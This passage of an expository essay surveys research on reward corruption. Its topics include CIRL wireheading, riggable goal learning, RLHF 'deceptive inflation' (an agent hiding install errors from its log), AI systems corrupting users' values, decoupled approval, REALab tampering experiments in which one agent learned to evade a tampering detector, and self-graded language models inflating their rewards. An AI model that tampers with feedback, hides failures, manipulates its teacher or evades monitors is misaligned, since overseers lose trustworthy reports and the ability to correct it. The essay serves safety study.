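An agent could instead infer its goal from what people do. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, it shares a reward function with a person, but only the person knows it. Such an agent uses its observations only as evidence about that function, not as a signal to maximise, and some researchers argued that it would therefore avoid wireheading.

Everitt and Krakovna devised a counterexample with two states, pictured here as a study and a workshop. A robot can go to either room or let its owner decide by pressing one of two buttons. The owner prefers the study. In the study, both buttons do the same thing, so the robot learns nothing from his choice there. In the workshop, he presses the button for the study, but the robot's sensor is faulty there and registers the other button. The robot trusts its sensors unless it has evidence against them.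 The best explanation of its observations is that the owner prefers the workshop, so it goes there and stays.

This robot was trying to do what its owner wants, but the result is the same as for a reward-maximising agent that finds a corrupt state with a high observed reward. It would help a little if the robot trusted a conclusion only after several sources had confirmed it, but we can rebuild the example with a group of rooms that all mislead the robot in the same way. The example only requires that nothing the owner does in the study reveals how he compares it with the workshop. The robot doesn't need to be able to go where its owner cannot, since chance could move them between the rooms.

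One reader objected that the example did not need a faulty sensor, because the error could lie in the person. Everitt agreed that the same model would cover someone who acts irrationally in some state because of drugs or propaganda, but he had chosen a sensor fault to avoid assuming an irrational person. An irrational person is harder to fix than a faulty sensor. Engineers can test a sensor, but a robot watching a drugged owner observes his behaviour accurately, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no one can tell from behaviour alone which parts of it are mistakes.

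The robot in this example comes to prefer the workshop only after it has misread its owner there, so it does not plan to corrupt its evidence. But an agent that can foresee how its actions will change the goal it learns has a motive to interfere in advance.

### Steering towards the easier goal

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a goal while pursuing it. The paper defines a *learning process* as a rule that takes the agent's history h, which is everything it has done and observed, and returns a probability for each possible reward function R. The agent also starts with a probability for each environment μ that it might be in.

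A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment fixes the goal beforehand and the history serves only as evidence about the environment. Formally, there must be probabilities P(R | μ), which do not depend on the agent's actions, such that for every complete history

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over all environments. A process is *unriggable* if the agent cannot shift its goal in expectation. To check this, we take the average of the reward functions that the agent may end up with, weighted by their probabilities. At every point in the agent's history, this average must be the same for every policy it could follow from then on. If it isn't, the process is *riggable*.

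Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent for career advice and adopts the answer as a goal. A child with the matching goal gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker, which is easy, and 1 for becoming a doctor, which is hard. The child always follows the same rule, but the kind of learning process it is depends on what the child believes about the parents.

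| The child's belief | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | half banker, half doctor | half banker, half doctor | unriggable but influenceable |
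| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | banker | doctor | riggable |

If the parents agree, the child only learns a fact. In the second row, the child cannot favour either career in expectation, but its choice of whom to ask still matters in a world where the mother would say banker and the father doctor. For the process to be uninfluenceable, that world would have to fix the goal with certainty as both banker, the mother's answer, and doctor, the father's answer, which is impossible. In the third row, the child picks its own career by picking whom to ask.

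If asking the mother also carries a penalty of 1, whichever career turns out to be right, the child in the third row still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 instead of the 1 it would get from asking the father. But for either fixed goal, asking her is a mistake. Without the penalty, the child would have had 10 instead of 9 as a banker, and 1 instead of 0 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, since the child's policy is worse by the standard of every goal it might adopt. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward never does this if its process is unriggable. But for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty.

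The same calculation applies to a single teacher whom the agent can persuade. Suppose a robot's owner is about to ask for a clean cellar, which is worth 1 to the robot. A sales pitch would lead the owner to ask for a clean hallway instead, which is worth 10, but making the pitch subtracts 1. A robot that adopts whatever goal its owner finally states will make the pitch, because it ends up with 9 rather than 1.

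Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a small grid. The money was one step away in one direction and the stethoscope one step away in another. The father stood one step from the start and the mother two, and every step carried a penalty of 0.1. The researchers took the mother's answer as the correct goal. They compared the ordinary agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, so that the second agent could not change its goal by choosing whom to ask.

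| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's goal | Reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor (the agent knows this) | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor (the agent knows this) | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Two independent coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

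In the first case, the agent asks a question whose answer it already knows, because its goal changes only when it asks. In the second, it refuses to ask. Until it hears the word "doctor", its goal remains an even mixture of the two careers, and the money is worth 5 under that goal. The third case is unriggable, but the agent still loses about half of the available reward by consulting the wrong parent.

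An unriggable process can even allow an agent to reverse its goal. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that changes its goal to a win for the opposing side. The expected goal is half a white win and half a black win whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent presses the switch and plays to lose.

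Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because if the environment fixes the goal, the agent's plans cannot affect what it expects the goal to be. The converse is only partly true. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, if they may enlarge the set of possible environments. Both processes then lead to the same best behaviour. This equivalence offers limited reassurance, because it also holds for the chess player that tries to lose. The equivalent process may also assign very odd goals to some environments. For the child with two coin-toss parents, one such goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

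Designers have a practical reason to accept some risk of rigging. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it is almost certainly riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, designers must settle in advance what counts as evidence about the goal, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They then can't correct a definition that turns out to be wrong.

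### Controlling what the teacher sees

An agent can also mislead its teacher without changing the teacher's values. Developers train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which learns rewards from people's choices between stretches of behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when these people see only part of what the agent does. The teacher in the paper reads a log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and tends to prefer the stretch with the higher expected reward under that belief. Because the usual method assumes that the teacher sees everything, it learns how good each stretch looks to the teacher, and the agent learns to make its behaviour look good.

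For each policy, let J be the expected true total reward and J_obs the expected total as the teacher estimates it. The teacher may overestimate some stretches of behaviour and underestimate others. If E⁺ is the average overestimate and E⁻ the average underestimate, then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent's policy with the truly best one:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that both E⁺ and J_obs are higher than under the best policy. The agent looks better because the teacher overestimates it more.
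- *Overjustification* means that both E⁻ and J are lower than under the best policy. The agent corrects the teacher's underestimate, but at the expense of the real task.

Scott Emmons, who worked on the paper, used examples from his childhood to explain deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. When his parents told him to clean the house, he could sweep the dirt under the couch, an example of deceptive inflation. An example of overjustification is that he could take a detour through the living room with his broom so that his parents, who were trying to watch television, would see him working.

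Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines the log, deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways to go wrong. Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The first policy then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the second. By the equation, its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher, so its E⁺ is higher, its E⁻ is lower, or both. A higher E⁺ is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ is overjustification.

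The main example is an agent that installs software. It earns a reward of 1 for installing the drivers of a graphics card. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on the card, and it earns another 10 if this works and loses 5 if it fails. The agent can also hide error messages from the log by adding code to the command. The teacher dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 6 instead of 5. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. When the log shows only the drivers, the teacher considers it equally likely that the agent stopped there and that it hid a failure.

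| Policy | True value J | Value to the teacher J_obs | Overestimate E⁺ | Underestimate E⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the drivers and stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA and log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

After a hidden failure, the true total is 1 − 6 = −5. The teacher sees only the line about the drivers and estimates the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. She overestimates the agent by 3 units, and since this happens half the time, E⁺ is 1.5. If the agent had logged the failure, she would have seen a total of −4. The agent therefore learns to hide its errors, although logging them gives a higher true total.

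With these rewards, hiding errors looks better to the teacher than logging them as long as the teacher puts the probability of a hidden failure below 5/6. But a more suspicious teacher can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the teacher is 90 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should now install the drivers and stop, for a total of 1, but to the teacher this looks like −4.4. Trying CUDA and logging the errors has a true value of −2.5 and also looks like −2.5, and no policy can look better. So the agent openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, to show the teacher that it isn't hiding a failure, and gets 3.5 units less true reward than if it had stopped after the drivers. Filan remarked that a designer who worries about an agent's mistakes might quite like this behaviour, since it keeps people informed.

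Neither failure requires the agent to think about the teacher's mind. Emmons stressed that the definition of deceptive inflation covers an agent that has learned by trial and error which behaviour gets good feedback. The definition also doesn't count every failure to inform people as deception. In his example, an agent that could have read out a telephone directory but didn't leaves the teacher knowing less than she might have, but her estimate of the reward is no worse.

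Lang and colleagues also tried a corrected method that accounts for what the teacher can see and what she believes. They tested it in four cases where the usual method chose the wrong policy, and it found the best policy in three. It failed in the case in the table above, where the log of a successful CUDA installation is the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Even with an accurate model of the teacher, her choices determine only an average of the rewards for these two outcomes, so the method may assign a very high reward to success with the messages suppressed.

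### Corrupting what people value

The teacher in the software example is wrong about what the agent did, but what she wants doesn't change. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, is concerned with AI systems that change what people want, and he distinguishes between unintentional and deliberate changes.

A system can corrupt people's values unintentionally while trying to help them. Dai compares human judgement to a trained image classifier, which works well on familiar pictures but can fail badly on slightly unusual ones. He suspects that people judge sensibly only within a small range of situations with unclear limits. A helpful system could lead them out of that range by giving them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or by answering their questions with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. A system that has its own goals or serves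 a rival could also corrupt people's values deliberately, because it can gain by changing them.

One objection is that people can reason explicitly and notice when their intuitions have stopped making sense. Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but notes that they sometimes fail in the same direction. He cites cults and conspiracy theories as cases where people have already exploited this weakness in others, and he expects the check to work less well against a more powerful manipulator. Kosoy, whose theory of delegation includes a fallible advisor, treats such failures of judgement as a special case of corrupt states.

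The two kinds of corruption need different defences. If an agent's objective gave it nothing to gain from influencing its teacher, it would have no motive to corrupt her deliberately. But other people's agents could still corrupt her, and an agent could still talk her into a mistake while sincerely answering her questions.

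## Separating feedback from the states that can corrupt it

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so nothing it sees elsewhere can contradict a corrupt reward. The house robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower, for example, can learn what showering is worth only in the shower, where the sensor doesn't work. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled reinforcement learning*, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. While in the kitchen, the robot could ask a person whether showering is worth anything.

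### Reports from other rooms

At each step, a decoupled agent in state s receives a report about a randomly chosen state s′, which may be s itself. The report gives an observed reward for s′, or is blank if the agent cannot learn about s′ from s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every report about another state is blank. A state now counts as corrupt if the agent receives any wrong report there. As before, the designers may know that some states are safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt.

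Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, each worth 0 or 1, where at most one state is corrupt (q = 1). Suppose the states are a kitchen worth 1 and a bathroom worth 0, and a faulty sensor in the bathroom shows a 1. An ordinary learner sees a 1 in each room and can't tell whether both rooms are worth 1, only the kitchen is, or only the bathroom is. It can rule out only that both are worth 0, since both rooms would then have to be corrupt.

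A decoupled agent can receive reports about both rooms in either room. If the two sets of reports agree, the agent can trust them, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt. Suppose instead that the agent is told in the kitchen that the kitchen is worth 1 and the bathroom 0, but is told in the bathroom that both are worth 1. It then knows that the kitchen is worth 1 and that one of the rooms is corrupt, but not which one. The bathroom is worth 0 if the bathroom is corrupt, and 1 if the kitchen is. Going back to either room wouldn't help, because the agent would get the same reports.

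We can solve the problem by adding a hallway.

| Where the agent is | Report on the kitchen | Report on the bathroom | Report on the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bathroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hallway | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bathroom must be worth 0, because if it were worth 1, the kitchen and the hallway would both be corrupt, which is one more corrupt room than allowed.

The general theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. It can then learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if every state meets at least one of two conditions:

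- the agent can receive reports about it in a state known to be safe
- the agent can receive reports about it in more than 2q states.

The second condition works because at most q of the reports are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right. The correct reports all agree, so they form a majority. With exactly 2q reports there can be a tie, as there was with two rooms. An agent facing two corrupt states therefore needs five reports. Everitt and colleagues add that somewhat less is enough if the agent identifies corrupt states as it goes and ignores them. In the example, only one room can be corrupt, so once the agent has identified the bathroom as that room, it can trust any single report it receives in the other two.

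This changes the prospects of the Bayesian agent, whose regret could be almost as high as possible with ordinary rewards. Under the conditions of the theorem, its regret is sublinear. The theorem doesn't promise fast learning, though. The proof lets the agent wander at random until it has received every possible report, and bounds the expected time by

4D × A²ᴰ × S³,

where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. For a grid of 25 tiles with four possible moves, D is 8 and the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. An agent that explored systematically would need far fewer.

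### Which kinds of teaching provide such reports

Ordinary rewards meet the conditions only if no state is corrupt. An agent that watches its teacher does somewhat better, because when the teacher turns left instead of right, the agent learns something about the states in both directions, but only those within a few steps. That may not be enough, as with the robot whose only evidence about its owner's favourite room came from the workshop with the faulty sensor.

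Everitt and colleagues consider two other kinds of teaching more promising. In the first, which Riedl and Harrison proposed in 2016, the agent learns values from stories such as novels, fairy tales and news reports. A story can describe almost any state, and the agent can hear it in many places, so having more than 2q sources is realistic. The agent may still find a state where it hears only stories that glorify it, but it can compare these with what it hears elsewhere. The second is a form of semi-supervised reinforcement learning in which a person occasionally makes a careful evaluation of a situation. The person can do this in a safe state such as the laboratory, where a single report is enough.

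Everitt and colleagues recommend combining several sources, noting that people learn their values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements. This is good advice for dealing with faulty sensors, because their errors depend on where the agent is, not on which state a report describes. But stories may share a prejudice, and a person may misjudge a situation just as badly in the laboratory as anywhere else. Everitt and colleagues accept that such human errors probably need different assumptions. If all states may be corrupt in a consistent way, the agent can't tell this from no corruption at all, and the No Free Lunch theorem applies again.

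Even occasional errors can defeat a majority vote if the sources share them. Suppose each of 25 sources is wrong with probability 0.3. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. If a common cause makes the sources always wrong together, the majority is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and adding more such sources doesn't help.

Developers have the same problem when they train language models on questions without known answers. One method samples many answers from the model and treats the most common one as correct. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if a hidden factor influences all the samples, the resulting reward is generally biased, even as the number of samples grows without limit. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a model rewarded for agreeing with its own most likely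 answer ends up giving that answer every time. If that answer was wrong, the model loses any chance it had of giving the right one.

### Corrupt rewards that stand out

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* shows that an agent can find corrupt states without outside reports if the corruption is "spiky", meaning that corrupt rewards stand out from those of nearby states. The agent then gets information about a state indirectly, from its neighbours.

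The method needs a measure of distance between states such that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Two states conflict if their observed rewards differ by more than that distance, in which case at least one of the states is corrupt. Roughly, the corruption is spiky if each corrupt state conflicts with at least one sound state and has more conflicts than any sound state. The algorithm ranks the states by their number of conflicts and removes them in order, starting with the one that has the most, until no conflicts are left. Sound states never conflict with each other, so the algorithm stops once it has removed all the corrupt ones.

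For example, suppose there are seven tiles in a row, neighbouring tiles are 0.1 apart, and the agent observes these rewards:

0.3, 0.4, 0.5, **1**, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3

The middle tile conflicts with all six others. Its immediate neighbours are only 0.1 away but differ from it in value by 0.5, and the outermost tiles are 0.3 away but differ by 0.7. Each of the other tiles has only this one conflict, so the algorithm removes the middle tile and stops. The agent also learns roughly what the middle tile is really worth, because a tile 0.1 away from a neighbour worth 0.5 must be worth between 0.4 and 0.6.

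After removing the corrupt states, the agent can use any common learning algorithm. In two simple gridworlds, the method found the corrupt tiles and the agent learned the best policy.

The designers have to supply the distance, so they must already know how quickly true rewards can change from one state to the next. If they get this wrong, the method may discard a valuable state, since a tile with buried treasure also stands out from its neighbours. The method also fails if the corruption is smooth, because there is no sudden jump to detect. The rewards 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 contain no conflicts, even if every one of them is at least 0.4 too high. A robot that flatters its owner a little more each day could produce a similar pattern.

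### Asking about one action and taking another

An agent that gains nothing by tampering may not need to know which feedback is corrupt. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) removes the incentive to tamper by changing which action the teacher rates. The teacher's rating, called *approval*, already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent only needs to pick the action with the highest approval at each step. Such a short-sighted agent has no reason to prepare for later tampering, but *MONA* notes that it can still gain by manipulating the source of approval within a single step.

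*Decoupled approval* removes much of that remaining gain. In each state, the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It draws two actions independently from its current policy, one to carry out and one to ask about. The second is the *query*.
2. It carries out the first action, which may corrupt the feedback channel.
3. It receives the teacher's rating of the query through that channel.
4. It makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the rating.

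Suppose a robot can either clean, which its owner rates 1, or tamper with the screen, which she rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to the rating the robot receives at that step. The robot currently chooses each action half the time.

| What the owner rates | Average observed rating of cleaning | Average observed rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action carried out | 1 | 10 |
| An independent query | 6 | 5 |

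In the first row, only the rating for tampering gets the extra 10 units. In the second, the robot happens to be tampering during half of the queries about each action, so both ratings rise by 5 and cleaning stays ahead by 1. If the robot tampers with probability p, both rise by 10p. Tampering still raises the ratings, but equally for both actions, so the robot learns to clean.

We can also see this in the update rule of one version of the method. The observed rating of a query k in state s is δ(s, k) + c, where δ is the owner's real approval and c is the amount added by tampering. The agent changes the parameters of its policy π in proportion to

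(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s).

The last factor is the direction that makes k more likely. Its average over all queries is zero, because the agent can make one action more likely only by making others less likely. The amount c depends on the action carried out and not on the query, so its average contribution is also zero. On average, the agent therefore makes the same update as it would with an intact channel. Tampering only adds noise, even if the owner doesn't recognise it or disapprove of it.

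Even if the agent chooses the two actions independently at each step, they can be correlated over the course of training. Uesato and colleagues tested the method with Q-learning on a problem with the same ratings as in the table. The policy changes during training, and when the agent mostly tampers, it also mostly asks about tampering. Queries about tampering therefore tend to coincide with inflated ratings, although they don't cause them. To correct for this, the agent has to make larger updates for queries it rarely makes. With the correction, it preferred the right action in more than 80 per cent of training steps in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction, it did so in only 15 runs, and without decoupling in none.

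The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, where an action may raise only the ratings of queries about itself. Suppose that, instead of tampering with the screen, the robot plays its owner an advertisement for robots that play advertisements. She really rates advertisements 0, but she rates them 10 right after seeing one. She always rates cleaning 1. If the robot plays advertisements with probability p, their average rating is 10p, which is lower than the rating for cleaning when p is below a tenth. A robot that rarely plays advertisements therefore learns to stop, while one that plays them more than a tenth of the time learns to play them all the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can often succeed when the agent rarely takes such actions, but they don't prove this in general.

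Another assumption is that the owner's approval is accurate. Decoupling makes this harder to achieve, because she has to judge an action without seeing its results.

### Blocks, apples and self-graded summaries

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world for testing whether agents tamper with their feedback. Most simulations deliver the reward through a protected channel, but in REALab the feedback is part of the world. REALab stores each number as the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks.

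In the main experiment, an agent earned 1 for each small apple it collected. It could also open a door to reach a large apple, which was worth 10 and ended the episode when collected. The ordinary learner ignored the apples and went straight to the blocks. Uesato and colleagues compared it with several other agents and recorded tampering whenever the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The teacher for the approval agents was a neural network that had learned the task with secure rewards and had not been trained to disapprove of tampering.

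| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learner with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learner with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably about how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The better of the two decoupled agents tampered no more often than that. But most of the improvement in true reward came from short-sighted approval rather than decoupling. The approval agents without decoupling mostly collected apples and tampered when their route happened to take them past the blocks. With policy gradients, decoupling raised the true reward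 by only 0.3, which is within the variation between training runs.

In a second task, where the teacher did disapprove of tampering, all the approval agents tampered in at most 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling mattered much more in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems where tampering could add more than the task was worth. The decoupled agent reached at least 80 per cent of the teacher's own true reward in all of these problems, while the agent without decoupling did so in only 35 per cent of them.

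A detector that catches one agent's tampering may fail against an agent trained to avoid detection. The tampering detector, another neural network, caught all the tampering by an agent that had trained without it. Uesato and colleagues then penalised a new agent whenever the detector indicated tampering, and ended the episode if the indication was strong. The agent eventually learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. An agent that gains from corruption could presumably also learn to avoid the sudden jumps that reveal spiky corruption.

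Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler kind of separation. They trained two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries and set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Accuracy was about 0.2 for a model that did not grade itself and was rewarded using an outside measure.

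Self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. So more than half of the gap was ordinary overconfidence, which separating the grade from the reward did not remove. On arithmetic and on classifying film reviews, where the right answer is clear, this overconfidence was close to zero or negative. The experiment did not test decoupled approval, since the models never took one action while getting feedback on another. Africa and Ting also warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

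### When the teacher changes for good

In REALab, moving one of the two blocks corrupts the feedback only until the next number is stored, but moving the other corrupts all later feedback. Kumar and colleagues intend the second kind to represent lasting changes in a person's preferences as well as broken equipment.

Decoupled approval can cope with some lasting changes. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that makes its user easier to satisfy over time. If she just rates everything higher, the ranking of actions stays the same and the assistant still learns the right policy. The same kind of change is more harmful if the teacher gives demonstrations instead of ratings. In REALab, each demonstrated action was stored as a number, so a shifted block turned it into a different action. One imitation learner lost about half of its true reward this way, and another lost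 about three quarters.

But the assistant may also change which actions the user prefers. Suppose it happens to persuade her, without being rewarded for it, that an assistant ought to be persuasive. She then gives high ratings to queries about persuasion, and the assistant learns to persuade her more. Decoupling does not prevent this, because the ratings accurately reflect what she now thinks. Reports from other states don't help either if they all come from her, since she holds her new view in every state. The assistant could rely on ratings she gave before the change, but then it would also miss every honest change of mind.

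## Delegating to an advisor who can be corrupted

Once an assistant has persuaded its user that assistants ought to be persuasive, her ratings are no longer a reliable guide for it. But if the assistant had let her choose its next action beforehand, she probably would not have chosen to be persuaded. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) builds a theory on this idea, in which the agent can hand any decision to an advisor. If the advisor avoids actions that would corrupt her, the agent can learn from her choices to avoid them too, without having to recognise corrupt feedback.

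### What the agent sees and what it aims for

When the agent delegates, it sees the advisor's choice and what happens next, but never a reward. The advisor knows the reward function and how the environment works, but the agent starts out knowing neither. This setup is a special case of the shared-reward game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Clouse studied similar delegation in 1997, but Kosoy found few theoretical results, and almost all of the research concerned Markov decision processes. Her theorem also covers environments where the next observation depends on the entire history.

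Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward n steps ahead has the weight exp(−n/t), where t is the planning horizon. Kosoy divides the weighted total of the rewards by the sum of the weights, so every policy has a value between 0 and 1. One unit of reward at the next step then adds only about 1/t to the value, while a trap can lower the value by as much as 1, however long the horizon is. The *loss* of an action is V − Q, where V is the value of acting optimally from now on, and Q is the value of taking this action first and acting optimally afterwards.

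Each of the agent's hypotheses describes an environment, a reward function and the advisor's behaviour. The agent *learns* a set of hypotheses if, whichever one is true, the agent's value approaches the best possible value as t grows. The agent's policy may depend on t.

### An advisor who rarely makes costly mistakes

The theorem allows the advisor to make mistakes, but costly ones must be much rarer than cheap ones. She is *β-rational* if, for every action a in every situation,

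probability of a ≤ exp(−β × loss of a) × probability of her likeliest action.

A higher β means a more careful advisor. A perfect advisor meets the condition for every β, and a Boltzmann-rational one meets it with equality. The condition implies that the advisor's most likely action has zero loss, because otherwise its probability would have to be smaller than itself.

This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and it avoids their impossibility result. The agent may still be unable to distinguish two reward functions if the advisor would behave the same way under both. But her most likely action is then the best one under both, so the agent can copy it without knowing which function is right. The condition rules out a reversed reward function, since that would make her most likely actions the worst ones.

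In the comments on the essay, Kosoy gives an example with three actions, pictured here as buttons. The fatal button leads to a trap where the reward is 0 forever. The idle button gives a reward of 0 for one step, the useful button gives a reward of 1, and neither changes anything. Suppose t = 10,000, β = 1,000, and the advisor is as careless as the condition allows.

| Button | Loss | Probability relative to the useful button | Probability |
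|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 0 | 1 | 0.525 |
| Idle | 1/10,000 | exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 | 0.475 |
| Fatal | 1 | exp(−1000) | practically 0 |

The advisor practically never presses the fatal button, but she hardly cares whether she presses the useful or the idle one, because a single step is worth little. An agent that always delegates is therefore safe but does poorly, losing about 4,750 of the 10,000 available units over 10,000 steps.

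The agent doesn't know which button has which of the three effects, so it has six hypotheses, one for each possible assignment. It delegates and counts the advisor's choices. After ten delegations, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it has seen her press two different buttons. If it has, the third must be the fatal one, and the agent has learned this without anyone pressing it.

Telling the useful button from the idle one takes much longer, because the agent sees no rewards and the advisor only slightly prefers the useful button. An agent that could see the reward would only have to try each safe button once. Suppose the task lasts exactly 10,000 steps, and the agent delegates for the first 1,600 and then always presses the button that the advisor pressed most often. That button is the useful one with a probability of about 98 per cent. The agent loses about 760 units while delegating and,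 on average, about 190 more because it sometimes settles on the idle button. Its total loss is about 950 units, a fifth of what it would lose by always delegating.

The agent delegates only at the start here because the environment has just one state apart from the trap. In an environment with more states, the agent may have to delegate again whenever it faces a choice it cannot yet judge.

### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

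Suppose first that nothing can corrupt the advisor. Kosoy's theorem states that if β grows faster than t^(2/3), the agent can learn any countable set of hypotheses. For a finite set, she proves this by constructing a policy. The agent computes each action's expected loss by averaging over its hypotheses. It takes the action with the smallest expected loss if that loss is below a certain threshold, and otherwise it delegates.

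A high threshold makes the agent lose too much by acting alone, while a low one makes it delegate too often. A reader of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains in the comments how this trade-off leads to the exponent, with the threshold written as 1/(β × t^(1/x)) and x still to be chosen.

1. When the agent acts alone, it loses at most the threshold at each step. Over about t steps, this comes to t^(1 − 1/x)/β.
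2. Each delegation costs about 1/β at most. An action with loss L has a probability of at most exp(−βL), so it contributes at most L × exp(−βL) to the expected loss. This product never exceeds 1/(eβ), however large L is.
3. The agent delegates about t^(2/x) times at most, so all its delegations together cost about t^(2/x)/β.

The two losses are the same size when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. Each is then about t^(2/3)/β, which shrinks to zero only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

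The limit on delegations in the third step comes from information theory. The agent delegates only when the expected loss from every action seems too high. The advisor's choice must then depend on which hypothesis is true, so the agent learns something from it. Kosoy proves that the amount of information is at least proportional to (β × threshold)², or t^(−2/x). An agent with N equally likely hypotheses lacks only ln N units of information, so it has no more reason to delegate after about t^(2/x) delegations. The square appears for the same reason that it takes about 1/d² tosses to notice that a coin is biased by a small amount d. In the example with the buttons, an advisor with β near t^(2/3) prefers the useful button to the idle one by a factor of about 1 + t^(−1/3), and the agent needs about t^(2/3) observations to notice this preference.

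An improbable hypothesis that predicts disaster could still undermine this argument, because it might keep the agent delegating while the agent learns almost nothing from the advisor's choices. Everitt raised a similar worry, writing that if there is always some chance that an action is infinitely bad, the agent will always be better off asking. Kosoy replied that no loss is infinite in her framework. The loss from a trap is at most 1, so the agent can accept some risk of a trap as long as that risk goes to zero as t grows. The policy in her proof drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below t^(−1/3), which is 1 per cent for t = 1,000,000. With six hypotheses that start out equally likely, the chance that it ever drops the true one is then at most 5 per cent.

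Dropping hypotheses is only a proof technique. Kosoy shows that if some policy can learn a set of hypotheses, so can an ordinary Bayesian agent that starts with a nonzero probability for each one and maximises expected value. How fast the agent learns depends on those starting probabilities.

In some environments, β grows fast enough without any special effort by the advisor. Suppose that rewards depend only on the latest action and observation, and that the advisor chooses actions based on the next reward, with the same care whatever the horizon t. Her β is then proportional to t, because one unit of reward is worth only about 1/t of the total value. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, the agent's regret in ordinary units of reward then grows no faster than t to the power 2/3, so a horizon a thousand times longer makes this bound only a hundred times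 larger.

The guarantee is weak at realistic horizons. With three actions, six hypotheses and β = t, the last formula in Kosoy's proof limits the average loss to about 362/t^(1/3). The loss can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds about 47 million steps. It is probably very loose, because the agent that counted button presses did well within 10,000 steps, and with a less careful advisor. But in an environment too complicated to work out by hand, it would be the only guarantee available.

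### Corruption as an avoidable event

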